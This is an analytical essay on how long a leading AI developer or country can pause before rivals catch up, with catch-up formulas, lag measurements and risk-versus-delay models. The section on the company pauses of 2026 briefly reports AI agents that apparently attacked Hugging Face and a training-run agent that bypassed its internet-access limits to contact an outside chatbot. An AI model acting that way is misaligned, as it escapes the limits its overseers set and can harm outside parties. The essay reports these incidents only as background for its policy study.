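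Limits on chip production work slowly. Developers can still use the chips already sold, and software research continues, so models keep getting stronger. The limits also raise costs for everyone else who needs advanced chips. A cap on training runs takes effect at once, but a surplus of chips can build up while it is in force. A government that wants a delay of more than a year or two could use both, with the cap holding back the largest models and the production limit keeping the surplus from growing.

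## How long a leader can wait before a follower catches up

When a limit binds only the leading developer or country, people usually estimate how long the leader can wait by its raw lead, which is the number of months since it was where the follower is now. A leader six months ahead seems to have six months to spare.

Catch-up time, the number of months a leader could stand still before a follower draws level, is probably longer than the raw lead, because followers borrow part of their progress. They copy published ideas, hire people from leading companies, train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, and sometimes steal. This borrowing, called diffusion, fades as the gap closes because there is less left to borrow. If the leader stops, the follower therefore moves quickly at first, then slows until it depends almost entirely on its own research.

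### The catch-up formula

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a follower to his takeoff model and derives a formula for this. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the follower's own research speed, and d the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. At first the gap shrinks by a + dG a month. Own research keeps removing the same amount, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. After t months the gap is (G + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d, which reaches zero when:

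**catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d**

If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, it was advancing at speed a + dG, so the raw lead is G/(a + dG). With almost no diffusion, the raw lead and the catch-up time are both about G/a. The more the follower relies on diffusion, the more the two differ.

The AI Futures Project puts the raw lead between the leading country and its follower at four to eight months and the catch-up time at roughly 12 months. Take a raw lead of six months. For the catch-up time to be twice as long, dG/a has to be about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader stops. It closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. If the gap is 100 points, the follower catches up like this:

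| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in six months and the rest in another six. Without diffusion, catching up would take about 30 months.

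The 80 percent figure is calculated from the two judgments about the lead and the catch-up time, not measured, and it changes a lot with them. Gan calculates that if the catch-up time stays at 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress when the raw lead is four months and 58 percent when it is eight.

Raw leads are easier to measure than catch-up times, so it is more useful to calculate the catch-up time from the raw lead than the reverse. If s is the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, the catch-up time is the raw lead multiplied by −ln(1 − s)/s.

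| Raw lead | No diffusion | 50% diffusion | 80% diffusion | 90% diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months | 20 months |

These figures assume that the follower's own research stays at a constant speed. In Gan's fuller model it accelerates, as the leader's does. Gan chose the follower's research speed so that a six-month lag would still give a 12-month catch-up. This makes the follower's own research only 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of compute, so this is the speed a follower would reach with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

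This seems too low for China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as having about a tenth of the compute of frontier companies, which in Gan's model would make their own research 32 percent as fast as the leader's. Gan calculated that a follower six months behind catches up in 9.1 months if its own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's, and in 7.6 months if it is 42 percent as fast. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore probably catch up in about eight and a half months instead of 12, unless it also uses its compute less well.

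### Slowing without stopping

A leader that slows down instead of stopping may never lose its lead. If it advances at speed v, the gap moves towards:

**(v − a)/d**

If v is at least as high as a, the follower's own research speed, the gap never closes completely. If v is lower, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes takeoff first.

In the example above, the leader was advancing at 16.7 points a month and the follower's own research contributed 3.4, so the leader stays ahead if it keeps at least about a fifth of its original speed. At half speed, the follower never overtakes, but the gap shrinks from 100 points towards 37. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months instead of 12. At a tenth of its original speed, the leader falls behind after about 16 months.

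Ordinary safety rules fall far below this threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If the leader in the example slowed by 2 percent, its catch-up time would eventually fall by less than a week.

When compute is growing for both sides, whether the leader stays ahead depends on the share of its compute that it devotes to capability research. In Gan's model, the leader devotes 50 percent at full speed and has to keep at least 0.86 percent to be sure of staying ahead. If the leader devotes only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The minimum is low because the follower's own research is weak. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and used it equally well,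 the same formula would give a minimum of 5 percent.

A follower that overtakes the leader may still not finish first, because once ahead it can no longer borrow the leader's advances. In one of Gan's examples, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first, less than four months after restarting. This result depends on the follower's research being slow, and it assumes that the follower does nothing decisive with its temporary lead. A government that fears a rival's cyberweapons, for example, might consider being two years behind a defeat, even if it expected to win eventually.

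### Measured leads in 2026

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through their developers. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so this lag is also a rough measure of the lag between China and the United States.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test favors open-weight models, because one can count as having caught up even if it is probably a little weaker. Requiring a higher score than the closed model's would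 have raised the average lag to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models at carrying out cyberattacks. The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require planning and carrying out a long series of steps, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The longer attacks are closer to real ones, but AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

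*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on a third measure, the Artificial Analysis index of everyday usefulness. A single model's lag can therefore double depending on the task.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows the same problem. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the top American models on key benchmarks. But none of the benchmarks Moonshot published covered cyberattacks, so they don't contradict Amodei. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights short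 coding problems and agent tasks. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's newer figure for the cyber lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's average for general capability rose slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a cyber lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested, in October 2026. These measurements fit reasonably well with the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months between countries, although that range is a judgment.

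### Why a benchmark lag is not a catch-up time

A benchmark lag measures how long after the leader a follower reached the same score, so it estimates the raw lead. Converting it into a catch-up time requires guessing how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion.

scaling01 also made a forward-looking estimate. If Chinese models stay on their trend, they will match Claude Mythos Preview, a very strong model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, about 11 months after its announcement. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai give a little under nine months. These are about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3, because Mythos Preview was a large jump and Chinese models have improved more slowly on this index. Even so, they aren't catch-up times. They assume that American companies keep releasing stronger models, from which Chinese companies can keep learning.

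Past cases vary even more. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. But only four months separated OpenAI's o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering, from DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open-weight model of that kind. A new method may be easier to copy than a model whose main advantage is the size of its training run. If so, a leader whose advantage is a method could not wait as long as one whose advantage is compute, even if both had the same lead.

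Public benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer than they are, because developers can train models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The AI newsletter Interconnects also suspects that the Artificial Analysis index no longer represents the true frontier. It expects open-weight models to stay close in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and can check answers automatically.

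Release dates also understate the lead. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it. Followers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for longer. However, AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

If Epoch AI's four-month estimate of China's lag is right and diffusion supplies half of Chinese progress, the United States could pause for five or six months before China caught up. Doubling the lag to correct for public benchmarks and putting diffusion at 80 percent gives 16 months. Both estimates are defensible. The difference hardly matters for a three-month pause, but after a one-year pause the United States would still be ahead only under the second estimate.

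### Distillation, copying, theft and export controls

Distillation, as the industry loosely uses the term, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute could keep up. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold, but less than tenfold.

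Distillation transfers skills unevenly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 84 percent on a mathematics benchmark, where R1 scored 97, but only 34 percent on a test of graduate-level science, where R1 scored 72. Distillation also helps a follower approach the stronger model more than pass it, so this kind of progress fades when the leader stops.

If a leader stops research but keeps selling its best model, followers can still distil that model by training their own on its outputs. The leader can wait longer if it offers the model only to selected customers, but it then gives up revenue.

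Followers can also reconstruct methods from public information or learn them from new staff. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But Epoch AI points out that even a follower who understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months for a training run. The leader also gains ideas and staff from followers.

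Open weights more directly shorten the time a leader can wait. If a company in the leading country publishes a model's weights, every follower immediately reaches that model's level. When a follower publishes its own weights, the leader can study them, but so can every other developer. A leader that waits may face many more rivals starting from nearly the same level.

Theft doesn't fit the formula, which treats diffusion as a steady flow. A thief who copies the weights of the leader's best model closes most of the gap in a day, then advances at the speed of its own research. A leader that has finished a dangerous model and is holding it back, as in Bostrom's advice to pause just before deployment, therefore depends on its security throughout the wait. If the leader stops before training that model, a thief has nothing as dangerous to steal. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slowing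 American companies would slow China too, because China would have weaker models to distil and weaker algorithms and models to steal.

Export controls on chips slow the follower's own research. Gan compared such measures with better security, for a follower that would otherwise take 12 months to catch up.

| Change | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
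| Follower's own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

None of these changes adds more than three months. Gan didn't estimate how hard each would be to achieve, so the table doesn't show which policy is best. For small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 10 percent adds a tenth of the raw lead, and cutting diffusion by 10 percent adds a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, both add about 0.6 months. Diffusion supplies most of the follower's progress at first, but the follower has to make the last part of that progress through its own research. If the raw lead is four months instead of six, cutting diffusion adds twice as much time as cutting the follower's research, and if it is eight months, cutting diffusion adds half as much.

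Epoch AI thinks the gap between China and the United States is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. It may widen, though Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Epoch AI is much less sure about what happens after that. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, argues that democracies hold a large lead in compute and should not squander it. Export controls could preserve that lead whether democracies use it to race or to pause. But leading companies can also use their compute to run more AI researchers than their rivals can, and a leader that stops capability research gives up this advantage while it waits.

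### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work for safety reasons in 2026. In July, OpenAI found that a large group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

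OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluations and tool use. It set no end date and said training would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October.

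No published measurement shows that rivals gained from these pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic must have done most of the work on it before OpenAI's September pause began. Open-weight models also show no sign of having drawn closer. In October, Epoch AI reported that they lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is no shorter than AISI's July figure, although the two organisations used different tests.

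An effect this small would be hard to detect. In the worked example, a complete two-week halt closes about two weeks, or 8 percent, of a six-month gap, while Epoch AI's estimate of the lag changes by two months with the choice of statistical test. OpenAI's August pause also covered only some of its training, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

If one American company pauses briefly, the rivals most likely to benefit are other American companies. scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on practically the same path on the Artificial Analysis index, so a company that pauses alone can lose its place within one round of releases. A government that stops all its companies at once can use the country's whole lead over foreign rivals, which is several months.

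## Finding the length of delay with the lowest risk

A leader that delays learns more about safety every month, but its rivals also draw closer. Early on, they are too far behind to finish first, so waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe. After several months, a follower may finish first with a more dangerous system than the leader would have built, and the total risk starts to rise. The safest delay can therefore end well before a follower is likely to catch up.

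### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that the leader's system carries a 60 percent risk of catastrophe without a delay, and that each month of safety work removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk. The follower doesn't delay, and its system carries a 70 percent risk. Whoever arrives first settles the outcome. If q is the chance that the follower arrives first, the total risk after a delay of D months is:

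**(1 − q) × 60% × e^(−0.05D) + q × 70%**

The chance q rises along an S-shaped curve:

**q = 1/(1 + e^(−(D − 12)/2))**

After 12 months, the two sides are equally likely to arrive first.

| Delay | Leader's risk | Chance that the follower arrives first | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | under 1% | 60% |
| 6 months | 44% | 5% | 46% |
| 8 months | 40% | 12% | 44% |
| 12 months | 33% | 50% | 51% |
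| 18 months | 24% | 95% | 68% |

The total risk is lowest with a delay of slightly more than eight months. With a delay of about 14 months, it is back to 60 percent, and any longer delay is worse than none.

In the first month, safety work lowers the leader's risk by about 3 points, and the follower has almost no chance of getting ahead. In the ninth month, safety work lowers the leader's risk by only 2 points. If the leader is still in front, the follower has about a 7 percent chance of taking the lead that month, which would raise the risk by more than 30 points. Waiting through the ninth month therefore adds slightly more risk than it removes.

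The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Best delay | Risk with the best delay | Risk after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 44% | 68% |
| Even chances after 4 months instead of 12 | 2.5 months | 58% | 70% |
| Even chances after 16 months | 11.5 months | 37% | 58% |
| Follower's risk is 60% | 9 months | 42% | 58% |
| Follower's risk is 40% | 12 months | 36% | 39% |
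| Safety work removes 2% of the risk a month | 8 months | 53% | 69% |
| Safety work removes 10% of the risk a month | 8 months | 32% | 67% |
| Catch-up date twice as uncertain | 8 months | 48% | 62% |

With even chances after four months, the best delay lowers the risk by only about 3 percentage points, because the risk without any delay is already 61 percent. If the follower's risk is 40 percent, even an 18-month delay is much better than none.

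The speed of safety research strongly affects how much a delay reduces risk but barely affects how long the delay should last. Faster research makes another month of delay more useful while the leader is ahead. It also makes the leader safer, so more is lost if the follower overtakes it, and the two effects nearly cancel. Someone choosing the length of a delay therefore needs to know more about the follower than about the pace of safety research.

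A leader may not know how quickly the follower can catch up. Suppose two cases are equally plausible: the follower has an even chance of catching up within four months, or within 12 months. The best fixed delay is then about five months, with an average risk of 54 percent. If the leader knew which case was true, the average risk would be 51 percent. A leader that doesn't know could get some of that benefit by watching the follower's progress and restarting early if the follower moved faster than expected.

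### Pauses and slowdowns in Gan's model

Gan's model with a follower shows the same trade-off in more detail. Gan assumes the follower gathers safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate, and that the danger from both programmes ends when either reaches top-expert AI. The table compares several options for the leader while the follower races. Totals may differ from the sum of their parts by a point because of rounding.

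| Leader's policy | Risk from the leader | Risk from the follower | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 12-month pause at the start, research compute moved into safety | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| 12-month pause at the start, all compute given to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| 0.85% for capability research, 25% for safety | 4% | 64% | 67% |
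| Ceiling on the monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% |
| Research must use older models | 51% | 36% | 87% |

The 12-month pause lasts as long as the follower needs to catch up, so the two are level when the leader restarts. Both then have models from the beginning of takeoff, which are not yet very dangerous. The leader has more compute and moves ahead again, so the follower is behind when the most dangerous models arrive. Gan's calculation treats the catch-up date as known. A leader unsure of that date would do better to restart sooner, as in the illustration.

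The pause reduces risk mostly through safety research. If the leader gives all its compute to customers for the year, total risk falls by 9 points instead of 51.

The results also depend on takeoff speed. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best solo pause starts at month 14.8 and leaves a 49 percent risk, compared with 87 percent if both sides race.

Two of the policies in the table make the leader's own programme safer but the world less safe. A risk ceiling slows the leader just enough to keep its monthly hazard below a limit. What Gan calls an R&D-model lag requires researchers to use models from some months earlier, which slows them because their AI assistance is weaker. Without a follower, the ceiling would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and the lag would lower it to 68 percent. With a racing follower, total risk rises from 80 percent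 to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the lag.

Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff. The ceiling has the most effect when models are most dangerous, and using older models is the greatest handicap when new ones are improving fastest. The leader then spends longer with very dangerous models while a less careful follower catches up. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. An early pause also lets the follower catch up, but at a time when that does little harm.

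A leader can also spread the delay over the whole takeoff by permanently limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research. Holding that share at 5 percent instead of 50 lengthens takeoff by 15 months, from 18 to about 33. If safety receives 25 percent of compute, the total risk is then 41 percent. Some of the reduction comes from the extra safety work, since raising the safety share to 25 percent without slowing down leaves a risk of 57 percent. Cutting capability research to 0.85 percent lengthens the delay to 29 months, but the risk rises to 67 percent because the follower spends much longer developing dangerous models close behind the leader.

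With safety at its usual 5 percent, risk follows the same pattern. It falls from 80 percent at full speed to 57 percent with a delay of about 20 months, which is roughly the best choice, then rises to 72 percent with a delay of 29 months. The best delays are longer here than in the illustration because a leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops.

### If the follower stays dangerous

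All these results depend on the danger ending when the first programme finishes. In Gan's example, the leader then uses its AI to stop or protect the other programme. If it can't or won't do that, the follower continues through its own dangerous stage after the leader has finished.

In that case, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the total risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower's programme is still likely to cause a catastrophe even though the leader's is much safer. Limiting capability research to 5 percent lowers the risk to 86 percent. The very slow 0.85 percent policy lowers it to 67 percent, so that policy is now better instead of worse. A slower leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower also takes longer and has more time to build up safety knowledge.

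The risk then depends heavily on the follower's own safety work. If the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader usually does, the 12-month pause leaves a 62 percent risk. If it keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 47 percent. A leader that expects its rival to continue should therefore publish safety methods that don't speed up capability research.

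The simple illustration changes in a similar way if both systems are eventually built and their risks are independent. Without a delay, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 88 percent. A 12-month delay by the leader lowers it to 80 percent, and a 24-month delay lowers it to 75 percent. Delay never raises the combined risk, but it can't bring it below the follower's 70 percent.

### Whether the follower is more dangerous

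In the illustration, a delay can be worse than no delay only if the follower's risk is higher than the leader's would have been without waiting. If both are 60 percent, a leader that waits too long loses its safety advantage but leaves the world no worse off than if it had launched immediately. People who oppose any delay because a rival might win therefore need to explain why the rival's system would be more dangerous than one the leader built in a hurry.

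One possible reason is that the follower does less safety research, which Gan assumes but doesn't measure. Another is a fear of permanent dictatorship, which can also be an existential catastrophe. The risk estimates for both sides should include dictatorship, since a leader can also misuse superintelligence. Someone who thinks a rival's victory carries a high risk of permanent dictatorship should choose a shorter delay than someone who worries only about misaligned AI.

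The race may also change how careful each side is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Each team in their model chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the chance of disaster. A team with a clear lead can take more precautions and still win, but when teams are close, a small sacrifice of safety can decide the race. More teams and greater hostility between them increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because teams that know they are close take more risks.

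This suggests the illustration makes long delays look too safe. It assumes the leader keeps all the safety it gained by waiting, even when the follower is only weeks behind. But a leader that has used up its lead may skip tests or abandon methods that would slow it down. The leader should probably restart before the eight-month point, so that it still has time to be careful with the last and most dangerous models.

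### Whether a temporary loss of the lead matters

In the illustration, the leader loses the race only if a rival finishes first, regardless of who is ahead along the way. If a leader can fall behind and still finish first, as in Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the chance of losing rises later than the catch-up time implies, so the leader can safely delay for longer.

That holds only if the follower can't use its temporary lead to disarm the leader. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, to dominate militarily. Factories, energy, alliances and logistics also affect the balance of power, and Bauschard thinks the idea that an AI lead would be decisive has been asserted more than demonstrated.

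Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the first country to build AGI could completely dominate the others. They warn that believing in such an advantage is itself dangerous, because it gives the country that is behind a reason to start a war before its rival builds AGI. A leading country that expects this reaction can't assume that racing is the safe alternative to delay.

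The opposing view is that AI will soon speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous advantage. A leader that lost its lead even briefly might then never regain it. This objection is weakest at the start of takeoff and grows stronger as progress speeds up, which is another reason for a leader to delay early if it delays at all.

### Whether the follower would slow down too

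In the illustration so far, the follower has raced regardless of what the leader does. Even partial restraint by the follower would make the risk much lower. If it slows by half a month for every month the leader delays, the best delay doubles to about 16 months and the risk falls to 32 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that share the danger but compete for a commercial prize. When one adopts the slow pace that would be best for all three together, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. How much they slow depends on how the prize is divided, and in other versions of the model they might not slow at all.

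High risk alone may not persuade a rival to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two sides that would both suffer from a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. Suppose either side's system has a 60 percent chance of killing everyone. If one side waits and the other launches, the side that waited still faces the 60 percent risk and loses the prize if there is no catastrophe. The risk therefore doesn't affect the choice, and each side launches. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which both sides launch at an expected loss.

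The cancellation is complete only if waiting makes no one safer. In the illustration, an eight-month delay lowers the leader's risk from 60 to 40 percent while the follower still has only a 12 percent chance of finishing first, so the leader has a selfish reason to wait. Tan's argument applies much better near the catch-up date, when waiting may let the follower launch first.

Other models give more reason for hope. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that two sides can both hold back if the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Each then prefers to be careful as long as the other is. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before a race begins, and that restraint is harder once both sides are racing.

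*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a race already under way between two firms, each of which advances its technology until it decides to stop. The danger at any moment depends only on the more advanced firm. A firm compares the percentage gain in profit from advancing further with the hazard of doing so. If another month raises its profits by 3 percent and carries a 1 percent hazard, it continues whatever its rival does. If the hazard is 5 percent, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too, because a firm that stops alone gives up profits and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates.

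If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before the point where the hazard outweighs the gain, but if they find out slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. Distrust can also make racing to disaster the only outcome, when each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. Faster detection usually helps, but when trust is moderate, initial improvements can make things worse because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

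In the model, a firm that stops can never restart, so it gives up more than it would in a temporary pause. A leader that can resume within weeks takes a smaller risk by pausing first, and a short, visible pause could show whether its rival is willing to follow.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related argument about countries. Racing is the best response to a rival that is certain to race, but no government can be certain that its rival will. A country that races also makes its rival more likely to race, and so creates part of the danger it fears. The argument is plausible, though early public reactions in 2026 gave it little support. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought America had to keep its lead over China. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global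 Times called an American proposal for slower progress an attempt to hold back China's AI.

### Amodei's extra year or two

Anthropic's chief executive made that proposal in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and then an attempt at global coordination.

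Amodei also said that the United States should keep its lead. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in his November essay that this lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. The previous section's estimates of how long the United States could pause ranged from five or six months to 16. The next table applies three catch-up times from that range to the illustration, assuming the country stops completely.

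| Even chances after | No delay | 4-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 61% | 56% | 69% | 70% |
| 12 months | 60% | 49% | 51% | 69.9% |
| 16 months | 60% | 49% | 37% | 69% |

A four-month stop lowers the risk in all three rows. A one-year stop lowers it much further if the follower is slow, but raises it if the follower is fast. A two-year stop by the United States alone raises the risk in all three rows.

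Amodei isn't asking for a complete stop, however, and slowing down makes an extra year more realistic. In Gan's model, the leader gains about 15 months by holding capability research at 5 percent of compute throughout takeoff. Gaining two years would mean cutting that share to about 1.6 percent. Either share is enough to stay ahead of Gan's weak follower. But staying ahead of a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute takes at least about 5 percent, so even the 15-month delay would leave no margin.

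Slowing the follower would help. Amodei supports tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and limits on unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion allows a pause to last three extra months, and doing both lowers the total risk from 29 to 18 percent. If the follower's own research is instead cut by a quarter, the total risk falls to 24 percent.

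The measures Amodei has since proposed would gain much less than a year. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would include a speed limit, requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated for the AI Futures Project that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and top-expert AI by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

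A delay of that length looks safe in the table, but its timing may be a problem. The waiting period is a form of the R&D-model lag that raises total risk in Gan's model, because it slows the leader most when models are improving fastest. Gan's result depends on a follower that races and does less safety work, so it doesn't show that Amodei's rule would do harm, but it suggests combining the rule with a limit on research compute from the start of takeoff. Lifland also prefers limiting research compute to blocking models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards.

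Anthropic has begun with a 14-day waiting period. It has also postponed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout takeoff, top-expert AI would arrive about four weeks later. Neither step puts the company's position at much risk or gives safety researchers much more time before dangerous models arrive.

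Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable at the end of a delay. In his second essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. In the illustration, if the leader has no follower, a one-year delay lowers its risk from 60 to 33 percent, and a two-year delay lowers it to 18 percent. This fits Amodei's earlier claim that the time would greatly reduce the risk. Reaching 1 percent would take almost seven years, or about four years at the faster rate of safety progress in Gan's model.

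Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they can without losing, while the government tries to slow the Chinese programme.

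## Pausing together with a rival

A leader that pauses alone has to restart before its rival overtakes it. If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, they later resume with the same gap between them. As long as both keep their word, there is then no point after which a longer pause raises the risk, as there is when the leader pauses alone.

In Gan's model, a race between the two countries carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month joint pause at the start of takeoff lowers this to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent for a 12-month pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can continue past the point where a lone leader would lose its lead. The risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month joint pause, 2.3 percent with 36 months and 1.5 percent with 48. Pauses of the same length reduce risk less if takeoff is slower. With a 36-month takeoff,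 a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 26 percent.

All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches top-expert AI. If each country's programme continues to completion, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent rather than 7 percent.

The gap comes mainly from the follower's weaker safety work. The leader moves its research compute into safety and removes almost 99 percent of its own later hazard in two years. The follower learns at half the leader's usual rate, so it removes only about 64 percent. Unless the leader finishes first and stops or protects the other programme, the follower goes through all of takeoff with far less safety knowledge. A country negotiating a joint pause should therefore care about its rival's safety research as well as its restraint.

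### Why there is less and less time to answer a cheat

Suppose the follower secretly resumes capability research while the leader stays paused. If it does so at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it first honors the pause for one year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the gap in capability has not changed.

The catch-up time shrinks because compute keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that begins after a year does its own research twice as fast. The time falls by less than half because the follower's borrowing from the leader doesn't speed up in the same way.

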